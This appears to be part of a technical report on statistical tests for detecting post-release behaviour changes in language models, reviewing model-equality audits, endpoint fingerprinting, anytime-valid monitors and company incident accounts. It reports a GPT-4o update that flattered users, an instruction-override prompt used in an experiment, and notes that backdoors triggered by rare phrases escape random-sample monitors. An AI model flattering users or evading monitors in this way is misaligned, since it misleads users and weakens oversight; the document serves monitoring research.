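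The result of a test on fixed prompts applies only to those prompts, which leave out requests nobody thought to include and become less representative as usage changes. A developer who also tests live traffic can compare the two results. If the model's behaviour is stable on the fixed prompts but shifts in live traffic, a change in what users ask is the likelier explanation.

### Differences too small to matter

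The null hypothesis of exact equality is almost never true, because traffic and the judge's errors always shift a little. If refusals rise from 12% to 12.3% and correct answers fall by the same amount, the energy statistic increases by 0.018 with 1,000 responses. With a million responses, it increases by 18, and the test will almost certainly raise an alarm.

An estimate of the size of the change is more useful at that point. Let D = Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)² be the energy distance between the true shares after release, qᵢ, and the reference. The observed distance is too large on average because it includes each response paired with itself. Without those pairs, it is

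D̂ = Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² − (1 − Σp̂ᵢ²)/(n − 1).

As in the power formula, the remaining error is approximately normal. If dᵢ = p̂ᵢ − pᵢ, the variance of D̂ is about 4V/n, with

V = Σp̂ᵢdᵢ² − (Σp̂ᵢdᵢ)².

An approximate 95% confidence interval is D̂ ± 1.96 × 2√(V/n). Huang and Huo give the two-sample result, which adds a matching term for the evaluation to the variance of D̂, 4V/n. That term is four times the variance of dᵢ among the evaluation responses, divided by m.

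D is measured in squared shares, which most people find hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it to a shift between two categories. Moving a share δ from one category to another gives D = 2δ², so the equivalent shift is √(D/2). If the observed shares in the five-category example came from 10,000 responses, D̂ would be 0.0011, with an interval from 0.0005 to 0.0018. That interval is equivalent to a shift of between 1.5 and 3.0 percentage points. If the reference also came from 10,000 responses, the range would widen to between 1.0 and 3.1 points.

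Like the power formula, this interval fails when the real shift is close to zero, a case that Huang and Huo's theorem explicitly excludes. A safer interval is based on how far the observed shares are likely to fall from the true ones by chance. With 95% confidence, √D lies within √(c/n) of the observed √Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)², where c is the alarm line calculated for the observed shares, here about 1.15. For the original 1,000 responses, the equivalent move could be anything from almost zero to 4.8 points, a range that the p-value of 0.038 does not show.

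The same formula provides a test with a tolerance. The developer decides before release how large a move is acceptable, converts it to a distance ε = 2δ², and raises an alarm only if

(D̂ − ε) / (2√(V/n)) > 1.645.

With 10,000 responses and a tolerance of one percentage point, the left side is 2.8 and the p-value is 0.003, so the shift is too large. With a tolerance of two points, the left side is 0.9 and the p-value is 0.17, so there is no alarm. But the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is within the tolerance. To claim that, the developer would have to reverse the test and show that the upper limit for D is below ε. In the example, the one-sided upper limit is equivalent to 2.9 points, so the data are insufficient to tell whether the shift is larger or smaller than two points.

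Even with a tolerance, it isn't safe to repeat an ordinary test every week at the 5% level. A developer who tests that often should use an anytime-valid test, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however many times they check.

Serious categories still need their own limits, because an increase of one percentage point can double the rate of unsafe help. If the developer can accept unsafe help in at most 1.2% of responses, an exact test at the 5% level on 10,000 responses raises an alarm at 139 or more cases, where 120 would be expected at the limit.

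## Experiments that alter a language model and test for the change

Researchers who alter a model themselves know whether an alarm is correct. They can test the altered model hundreds of times to measure power, and an unaltered copy to measure the rate of false alarms. The published experiments of this kind use tests closely related to the one-sample energy test, mostly two-sample tests on the text itself or on scores assigned to the text.

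### Treating every text as its own category

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in the preprint *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to let users check whether a company that hosts an open model serves the version its developer released. They altered each of five models from Meta and Mistral in known ways. Some versions stored the parameters at 16, 8 or 4 bits of precision instead of 32. Another had a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider later recognise text its model generated.

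Each basic test compared 250 texts from the original model with 250 from the altered one. Each text continued one of 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages for up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and each sample had about ten continuations per fragment. The test statistic was the maximum mean discrepancy, which is equivalent to an energy distance. Its kernel gave two texts a nonzero similarity only if they continued the same fragment. The researchers estimated the null distribution by drawing both samples from the original model 1,000 times.

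The experiments compared several ways to measure the similarity of two continuations. The simplest assigns a 1 if they are identical and a 0 otherwise. This kernel corresponds to the discrete distance, so the test is the two-sample energy test for categories, with every possible text as a category. But two continuations of 50 tokens are almost never identical, and if no text occurs twice in the samples, the statistic is zero however much the model has changed.

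The Hamming kernel instead counts the positions at which two continuations have the same token. It amounts to running the categorical test at each position, with the tokens as categories, and adding up the results:

Σₜ Σᵥ (share of token v at position t in one sample − its share in the other)².

Common tokens recur at a given position even when whole texts never do, so this version still has matches to count. The two kernels are the same when continuations are a single token long. The table shows the percentage of tests that raised an alarm at the 5% level, with about ten texts per prompt.

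| Prompts | Change to the model | Exact match | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, five languages | None | 1% | 5% |
| | Watermark | 4% | 100% |
| | 8-bit precision | 4% | 79% |
| | 4-bit precision | 5% | 93% |
| Coding tasks | None | 5% | 6% |
| | Watermark | 46% | 99% |
| | 8-bit precision | 16% | 32% |
| | 4-bit precision | 77% | 100% |

Exact matching does better on code, presumably because short programs repeat more often than prose. Its failure on Wikipedia doesn't imply that it would fail on behaviour categories, because with five labels and 1,000 responses, every label occurs many times. Like the Hamming kernel, a judge that sorts responses into categories makes it possible to compare texts that never repeat exactly.

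The Hamming kernel, like the earlier distance that counted mismatched marks, compares each position separately and so ignores which tokens occur together. This may partly explain why the Hamming test had trouble telling 16-bit models from 32-bit ones. Its power to detect that change rose only slowly with more data, while other tests in the comparison reached full power.

Across all the kinds of change, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% with ten texts per prompt. Power varied widely between models. The test detected 8-bit precision every time in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 6% of the time in Google's Gemma-2 9B, which is about the false-alarm rate. Using more texts per prompt can raise power a lot. When Gao and colleagues compared texts by character, which is harder, power against the 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B rose from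 30% with ten texts per prompt to 96% with fifty.

Further training was easier to detect. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, and after one pass the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia prompts. Fine-tuning a model for one task is therefore likely to change its output on others, though not necessarily in ways that matter.

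In the appendix of the same paper, the researchers also tried one-sample tests, which use the original model's probabilities as the reference. The one closest to the test in this report sums the squared differences between observed and expected counts, which gives n times the energy statistic. The full sum would have about 5 × 10²⁵⁶ terms, one for every possible text, so they included only texts that had occurred.

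Even in this truncated form, the sum of squares was one of the two best one-sample tests, along with the version of Pearson's test that has a minimum denominator. The likelihood-ratio test was among the worst. With fewer than 1,000 texts, the best one-sample tests beat their two-sample counterparts. They did worse than those counterparts in larger samples, which Gao and colleagues attribute to bias from the missing terms. A table of five behaviour categories has only five terms, so a developer can include them all.

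### A different text is not always different behaviour

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the Hamming test to check 31 endpoints, the addresses through which companies offer a hosted model. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which served four Llama models. The researchers flagged an endpoint only if its texts differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's release, since both are common ways to run a model. They flagged 11, including all four from Perplexity and all four from Amazon. Each check cost less than a dollar.

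The audit cannot measure power because nobody outside the companies knew what had been done to these endpoints. For some of them, the researchers also measured how often the model solved coding tasks, which shows whether the flagged differences affected coding performance. Perplexity's version of Llama-3.1 8B solved 6%, compared with 67% for the 32-bit original, so the flagged difference reflected a serious problem. The version from the company Fireworks solved 68%, yet the test flagged it every time on the same tasks. Across all pairs of versions, the distance between texts explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap.

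A test with two categories, solved and not solved, would have flagged Perplexity's version and passed the one from Fireworks. Gao and colleagues note that such coarse categories can miss real differences between models. This is partly an advantage for behaviour monitoring, because a developer usually doesn't want an alarm when only the wording has changed.

Coarse categories can also detect changes that are hard to see in the text. In the same data, Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of the coding tasks at 32 bits but only 39% at 16 bits. With 200 responses from each version, a simple count of solved tasks would reveal a gap of that size almost every time. (It is a surprisingly large gap for a small loss of precision, so something else about the two set-ups may have differed.)

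### Weaker results in a 2025 re-test

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) reran the Hamming test and found that its power to detect reduced precision in smaller models was always below 20% and usually close to 5%. That agrees with the first paper's results for Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B but not with the 79% it reported for Llama-3 8B. The 77.4% median is therefore a poor guide to the test's power on any particular model.

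They also considered a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. For the larger models, where the test had initially worked, its power fell to about 5% when 20% of the texts came from the 8-bit version. If a fraction w of responses comes from the altered model, every difference in shares is multiplied by w, and the energy distance, which squares those differences, by w². At 20%, the distance is 4% of its full value, so the test needs about 25 times as many responses for similar power. A developer who releases an update to a fifth of users faces the same loss when monitoring everyone together, but can avoid it by testing the updated fifth separately.

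Cai and colleagues also object that genuine copies of one model can differ. They write that the distance can be quite large even with a reputable provider such as Together.ai, but they give no figure and cite the first paper, in which every Together.ai endpoint passed. Their own evidence is more convincing. They set Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B to choose the most probable token at every step, which should remove all randomness. They then sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to copies on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and small variations in how graphics processors do arithmetic.

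Such differences need not affect behaviour. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% in its original form and 77.8% when quantized to 8 bits. A test on behaviour categories would ignore most differences in wording, but differences in hardware, software and settings between evaluation and deployment could still affect the result. A developer can measure this effect before release by running the same model in both environments and comparing the share of responses in each category.

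Large samples can reveal a small change in a mixture of two models' outputs. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) asked how soon a user would notice that a provider was replacing one model with another. They had two OpenAI models, since retired, write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and mixed the texts in different proportions. They then scored each text on features such as length and emotional tone, and compared the distributions of each score with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

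Word count was the most sensitive feature. With 11,000 texts in each sample, it detected a change of three percentage points in the mixture 97% of the time but never detected a two-point change. With 22,000 texts, it detected a two-point change 84% of the time. This fits the usual rule that doubling the data reduces the smallest detectable change by a factor of about 1.4. Several more elaborate features, including one for analytical language, failed to detect the change at nearly every setting. A developer who chooses uninformative categories could likewise miss a change.

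In a second experiment, the researchers had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with its normal instructions and 3,000 with each of two additions to them. Both additions began by telling the model to ignore what followed. One then described it as the darkest and saddest model ever, the other as the brightest and happiest. The resulting reviews looked normal, but their average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad addition and to 0.48 with the happy one. The p-values were below 10⁻²⁴. Because both additions lowered the average, the direction of the shift did not reveal its cause.

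### Checking every week

Each of these experiments runs one test on a sample of fixed size, but a developer who monitors a released model will test repeatedly. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

A stricter weekly cut-off, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per test, keeps the yearly rate at 5%. In the five-category example, this raises the cut-off for the energy statistic from 1.04 to about 2.7. The power of a single test to detect 30 of 1,000 correct answers becoming refusals then drops from 77% to about 30%. If the change lasts, weekly testing would still detect it within four weeks about three times out of four. But each weekly test leaves out the evidence from earlier weeks.

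Anytime-valid tests accumulate that evidence. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each new response, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case, the gambler's wealth stays at 1 on average or falls, whatever the betting strategy. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 20. This limit holds even if the developer checks after every response for as long as the model is in use. Statisticians call the gambler's wealth at a given point an e-value.

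Suppose the reference rate of unsafe help is 1% and the gambler bets that it has risen to 2%. Each unsafe response then multiplies the wealth by 2%/1% = 2, and each other response multiplies it by 98%/99%, or about 0.99. If the rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. The wealth after 1,000 responses depends on how many were unsafe:

| Unsafe responses in 1,000 | Gambler's wealth |
|---|---|
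| 10 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 50 |

With 20 unsafe responses there is an alarm, but the evidence is weaker than in a single planned test because the bet allows checking the results at any time. The exact p-value for 20 was 0.0033, while the bet gives 1/50 = 0.02.

The trade-off is worthwhile for a developer who would otherwise test every week. If the true rate of unsafe responses is 2%, the gambler reaches 20 after about 850 responses on average. A weekly exact test at the stricter cut-off would need 22 unsafe responses in 1,000 and would have only about 36% power, so it would take nearly three weeks on average to detect the change.

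The bet has to be roughly right. If the true rate is 1.5%, a gambler who bets on 2% needs about 8,000 responses, compared with about 3,000 for one who bets on 1.5%. The method also works with many categories. Each response in category i multiplies the gambler's wealth by qᵢ/pᵢ, where qᵢ is the gambler's guess at the category's new share. The gambler can change the guesses over time, as long as they use only earlier responses.

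### Audits of toxicity and translation

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, later published at the ICLR 2025 conference, have a neural network learn the bets. Each prompt goes to both the original model and the current one. A scoring program rates both responses from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. If the scores are b and b′, the wealth is multiplied by

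(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where φ is the network, trained on earlier responses to tell the two models apart. If the models behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average, so the gambler expects no gain.

The tolerance ε is the largest distance that does not count as a change. The distance is the difference between the average outputs of φ, where φ is the permitted network that makes this difference largest. It is like the maximum mean discrepancy, but with neural networks in place of a table of scores. If the distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the false-alarm limit still holds.

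For the main experiment, the researchers removed the safety training from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, by training them on unsafe answers. They saved ten versions of each model during this training. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama version closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. On unaltered models, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

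In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on unrelated tasks, such as classifying text or describing code. All five resulting models became more toxic on average. One of them, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, became more toxic than a model trained specifically to refuse less. The researchers set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance produced by ordinary changes in the sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five models every time with up to 4,000 prompts. As the tolerance approached a model's actual distance from the original, the test detected that model less often, as intended.

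A suitable tolerance depends heavily on what the developer chooses to compare with. In the translation experiment, Richter and colleagues allowed as much change as the model showed when its prompt included a few worked examples. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation:

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, plain prompt | 0.168 | 0.079 |
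| Llama 3, prompt with examples | 0.177 | 0.121 |
| Aya-23, a multilingual model | 0.297 | 0.123 |
| Tolerance | 0.0072 | 0.0604 |
| Result for Aya-23 against Llama 3, plain prompt | Nearly always detected after 100 prompts | Never detected in ten runs of up to 600 prompts |

Among the larger models, Aya-23's average score was more than 50% higher than Llama 3's with a plain prompt. The test still correctly flagged no difference, because adding examples to the prompt had almost the same effect and so made the tolerance eight times larger. But a developer could not have learned from the result whether translations had improved.

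The unit of the tolerance is also hard to interpret. The estimated distance depends on how much data the network has seen. For two of the more toxic models, the estimate kept rising until the researchers had used the whole dataset. A tolerance in percentage points, like the one for the energy distance, is easier to explain and agree on in advance.

The researchers also compared their method with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every 25 prompts. In 24 runs on each of three unaltered models, the repeated test gave four false alarms in total and the betting test gave one. This is weak evidence that repeating a test produces more false alarms, although in theory the effect is severe. An ordinary 5% test of an average, repeated 160 times as data come in, gives a false alarm about 40% of the time. The repeated test probably gave fewer here because both sets of responses were to the same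 prompts, which lowers the ordinary test's false alarm rate below its nominal level, as in the earlier example of a fixed set of prompts.

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, a random sample of 4,000 prompts contains no such prompt about two times out of three. The energy test and any other test on a random sample of responses have the same limitation.

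### When the prompts change but the model does not

In these experiments the prompts came from the same source before and after the change, and were often identical, so the researchers could attribute a difference to the model. A developer who watches live traffic cannot do this, because the prompts may change too. An experiment from October 2026 shows how strongly the prompts alone can affect a test on categories.

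*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as possible topics for a news article. One of its monitors counts the model's choices in a window of 50 items and compares the counts with reference frequencies, using Pearson's statistic. Apart from the denominators, this is almost the test in this report, but it runs continuously. To account for repeated testing, the researchers simulated 200 streams of items without a shift and set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of the streams raised an alarm at any point. A developer with a known reference can set a threshold for the energy statistic in the same way, by simulating many years of weekly samples and recording the largest value in each year.

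The test streams had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 in which the mix had changed. In one kind of shift, some news topics became up to 10 or 100 times as common as others, though each article still looked ordinary by itself. The label counts revealed this shift in 95% of streams for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 99% for one with 4 billion, after about 36 items. When only half of the later items came from the new mix, the rates fell to 80% and 86%. Monitors that tracked the model's confidence or the general content of the inputs detected the shift in at most 1% of streams.

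The test is this fast only for such large shifts. If the rate of unsafe help doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number of unsafe responses in a sample of 50 would rise from 0.5 to 1.

The test raised false alarms in 6% of new streams for the smaller model and 10% for the larger, above the 5% target. Saeed and colleagues conclude that their simulated alarm lines were somewhat too optimistic. They may be right, but each figure comes from only 50 streams. Even if the true rate were 5%, 50 streams would produce five or more false alarms, as they did for the larger model, about one time in ten.

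These detections are useful for tracking what users are asking, but they would all mislead someone testing whether the model had changed, because the model was the same throughout. A developer would need to correct for the new mix of prompts before treating such an alarm as evidence about the model.

None of these experiments includes users' reactions to the model. If an update makes the model refuse more often, some users will rephrase their requests and others will take them elsewhere. Because the update itself has changed the mix of prompts, a correction that treats the new mix as an outside influence can remove part of the change the developer is trying to detect.

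## Repeated checks of public model services

A monitor can check a live service by repeatedly sending it the same prompts, which rules out changes in traffic as the cause of any difference in its outputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, a preprint from March 2026, describes such a monitor and is the closest published use of the energy distance on deployed language models. Three of the four researchers work at Project VAIL, which runs the monitor and publishes its results.

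### Fingerprints made from first tokens

The monitor sends each prompt in a fixed set to an endpoint several times, for a total of 800 requests. According to the conference version of *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, it keeps only the first token of each response and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token as a point in space. The 800 points are the endpoint's fingerprint, which the monitor can usually produce within ten minutes.

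To compare two fingerprints, the monitor calculates the energy distance between the two sets of points for each prompt and adds up the results. It uses the straight-line distance between points and does not compare any response with itself.

Each token always has the same embedding, so this is almost a test on categories, where the tokens are the categories and the embedding sets the distances between them. If all tokens were equally far apart, each prompt would contribute the sum of squared differences in token shares, up to a constant and the effect of leaving out self-pairs. As with the earlier sum over prompt types, opposite changes on two prompts can't cancel out.

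Unlike the one-sample test, the monitor compares two samples and computes its p-value by permutation, shuffling the responses to each prompt separately. A limit formula using the eigenvalues for all prompts together would be unreliable with so few responses per prompt, for example only 20 each if there were 40 prompts.

The monitor repeats this test every few hours and combines the p-values into a running measure of evidence, using the e-values described earlier. The paper doesn't specify how it converts p-values to e-values. A common choice is to multiply the gambler's wealth by 1/(2√p), which averages 1 when nothing has changed. A p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the wealth by 5, so two in a row raise it from 1 to 25, above the usual threshold of 20. Once the evidence passes the threshold, the monitor records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

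Every comparison uses the same baseline until an alarm. This is a weakness because an unusual baseline tends to make all later p-values too small, so the gambler's bets are no longer fair. If the monitor multiplied e-values with the formula above and tracked a single yes-or-no behaviour, with fingerprints of equal size, about one baseline in six would eventually cause a false alarm, whatever the threshold. A one-sample test with an exactly known reference avoids this problem because the p-values from separate samples are independent.

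The paper's p-value formula also leaves out the one that the standard formula adds to both the numerator and the denominator. The p-value can therefore be zero, which this conversion turns into infinite evidence. With 1,000 shuffles, an unchanged endpoint would produce a zero about once in 1,000 fingerprints, or about twice a year at six fingerprints a day.

### Planned changes and real ones

To test the monitor, the researchers hosted models on their own machine, took hourly fingerprints, and made one change at a time:

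| Change | Detected after |
|---|---|
| Qwen model replaced by a Llama model | 1 fingerprint |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B replaced by Qwen3 0.6B | 1 fingerprint |
| Different software for running the model | 1 fingerprint |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision | 1 fingerprint |
| Temperature lowered from 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 fingerprints |

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. No single comparison for temperature was convincing, so the slow result shows the benefit of accumulating evidence across comparisons.

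The researchers report no false alarms but don't say how many fingerprints they took while nothing was changing. Even 100 such fingerprints without a false alarm would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3% per fingerprint, or about five false alarms a week with hourly fingerprints.

The monitor tracked Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at several hosting companies. In November 2025 it recorded no changes at Moonshot's own endpoint, but nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. In December it flagged a change at Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The paper gives no evidence that Parasail's responses became better or worse.

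DeepInfra's alarms are harder to interpret because a host may spread requests over machines with different hardware and software. Responses from the same ten minutes can then resemble each other more than responses from different hours, but the permutation test treats them all as independent, so the clustering problem applies here too. The researchers acknowledge that such an endpoint may be "always somewhat unstable" rather than changing from one state to another.

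An endpoint can also be stable but wrong from the start. Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* distinguishes stability over time from fidelity to the version released by the model's maker. Comparing a deployed model with its evaluation is a question of fidelity, so a developer should keep the evaluation's fingerprint as a permanent reference instead of replacing it after each alarm.

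### Prompts on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues reduce the cost by choosing prompts whose outputs are unusually sensitive to changes in the model. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score. At a temperature close to zero, it nearly always picks the token with the highest score, so a small change to the model usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are tied for the highest score, the model picks each about half the time, and a tiny change can break the tie.

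Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, prove a general version of this. If a small update changes the score of token i by sᵢ, the strength of the signal in each response is

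(1/τ²) [Σpᵢsᵢ² − (Σpᵢsᵢ)²],

where τ is the temperature and pᵢ the token's probability. The expression in brackets is sᵀCs, with the same covariance matrix C that determines the null distribution of the energy statistic. When one token has the highest score, the brackets shrink towards zero faster than 1/τ² grows as the temperature falls. When two are tied, the brackets stay at (s₁ − s₂)²/4 and the signal grows without limit.

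The researchers find such prompts by sending random single tokens to an endpoint three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 responses to each of five prompts as a reference, and later collect three new responses to each. The test statistic is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of first tokens, averaged over prompts. For a prompt with two possible answers, the energy distance is twice the square of the total variation distance, so both measures rank results on that prompt in the same order.

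In the laboratory, the researchers altered nine models with up to 9 billion parameters by training them further, deleting parameters or adding noise. They measured success by the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing. At the equivalent of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks, the new method reached 0.90. The Hamming test from the earlier audit of 31 endpoints reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. When models were altered by a single step of further training, the new method reached 0.87.

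These figures are less impressive if the scores are used to trigger alarms. If both sets of scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, 0.90 would correspond to a power of about 57% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A 5% rate is far too high for an hourly check, so a single high score shouldn't trigger an alarm.

For the live test, the researchers searched 93 commercial endpoints and found suitable prompts on 53. They checked those 53 once a day for 23 days, and counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this rule. Hourly checks at the same prices would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

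A public changelog from the hosting company Together AI confirmed one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different Mistral model with 14 billion parameters. Two other changes affected a DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that these hosts may have made the same replacement that Together AI announced on 23 January, but another company's changelog is weak evidence of that.

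The four-day rule makes false alarms from chance unlikely, but it probably missed some real changes. If a model gave two answers equally often and now always gives one of them, the distance is exactly 0.5, which is the threshold. The method also fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible. This happened with two of the 131 endpoints in a separate search.

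An earlier method from the same first author uses the token probabilities that some services report. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. When the researchers asked providers about these, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The paper concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive, which is a little strong, since 85% of the endpoints showed no change in that time.

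The main limitation of all these methods for behaviour monitoring is that an alarm doesn't show what changed. A random token on the border between two answers is useful because almost any update, even a harmless one, affects it. The first token of a response can sometimes indicate a refusal, but it can't show that the model invented a source in the third paragraph. Since such a monitor costs little to run, a developer could use it to decide when to rerun the full behaviour evaluation.

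### Changes that companies found after release

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of model behaviour that changed after release without enough warning from their evaluations. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's model Claude writes and edits software.

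| Change | In place | Days | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users and validates their doubts and anger | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 | Looked good, but none tracked this in the release process |
| Fault in some Claude Sonnet 4 responses | 5 August – 4 September 2025 | 30 | Did not show the problem |
| Fault in some Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 responses | 26 August – 5 September 2025 | 10 | Did not show the problem |
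| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | 34 | Slightly worse results, accepted for speed |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | 15 | Did not show the problem at first |
| Claude Code has to write shorter messages | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 | No decline at first, then 3% in broader tests |

The change in the GPT-4o update would have been easy to detect with a category for what OpenAI calls sycophancy. If the share of sycophantic responses had doubled from 5% to 10%, a sample of 1,000 responses would almost always have shown the increase. But a developer could have run the same count before release. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good.

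The result also depends on the reference. If the reference came from an evaluation of the updated model, the deployed model would match it, and the energy test would correctly show no change. To detect the problem, OpenAI would have needed to compare the update with the previous version or with a rate it considered acceptable.

The 2025 faults at Anthropic are a better case for monitoring after release, because they arose in the infrastructure that served the model. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations didn't capture the degradation users were reporting. The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of the company's account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

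Suppose the fault turned half of the affected responses from correct answers into refusals. With the five-category reference from earlier, 1,000 responses from the worst hour would give an energy statistic of about 13, compared with an alarm line of 1.04. At the initial rate of 0.8%, only four responses in 1,000 would change, and the developer would need about 56,000 responses for roughly 77% power. The developer could therefore have detected the fault from counts at its peak, but probably not in early August.

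Fixed prompts would not have done much better at the start. A fingerprint of 800 requests would have included about six affected responses. The test by Chauvin and colleagues sends 15 requests a day, and on almost nine days out of ten, none of the responses would have been affected.

When users reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was getting worse, the team blamed several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no large issue that would explain a consistent decline. Category counts might have shown the shifts in behaviour, but not their causes.

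### Counting what nobody thought to count

OpenAI's most detailed example of a behaviour count is its count of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in ChatGPT. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of the two words asked the team to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

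Counting mentions before and after the release showed the change clearly, but only because someone had suggested the category. A sample of 1,000 responses might also have been too small. If one response in 10,000 had mentioned goblins before the release, the expected number in the sample would have risen from 0.1 to less than 0.3. Counting a word doesn't require a language model, so a company can search far more responses than it could afford to classify with one.

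Mentions of goblins were also concentrated in a small part of the traffic. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI traced the mentions to a reward used in training that personality, which favoured metaphors with creatures. A monitor with fixed prompts and default settings would have missed most of the mentions.

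The Claude Code changes of 2026 show the same limitation more clearly. Anthropic says that none of them affected its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to Claude, so a monitor that sent fixed prompts through the API would have found nothing wrong. Even inside Claude Code, a monitor would have missed the lost reasoning unless it left a session idle for over an hour and then continued it. Fixed prompts are good at detecting a changed model, but their results are weak evidence of how it behaves on prompts or in situations that the monitor doesn't include.

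The 3% decline from shorter messages was also small enough to be mistaken for chance variation. If it means that the share of tasks solved fell from 80% to 77%, an evaluation would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version to detect the drop 80% of the time. Running the same tasks with both versions would reduce that number.

Counts from real use did point to a change. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, in which the model reads files, edits them or runs commands. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but InfoQ notes that the symptoms in the two accounts match closely. Laurenzo's counts covered situations that a fixed set of prompts would probably have missed, but because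 the prompts weren't fixed, a change in the tasks could explain some of the shift.

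## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour against production traffic

In most of these incidents, nobody had published a forecast of how often the behaviour would occur, so people could only compare one period with another. OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour using deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next response in old conversations, and then compared the forecasts with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic. This is the most direct published test of whether rates measured before release match those afterwards.

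### How OpenAI made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for the responses of a new model X to prompts from conversations with an older model Y. They use the rate of a misbehaviour among those responses as the forecast of its rate after X's release. GPT-5.2 was the predecessor of GPT-5.4 when OpenAI released the newer model in March 2026, so the forecasts are the 5.4 → 5.2 rates. Each simulation covers a single response, because simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

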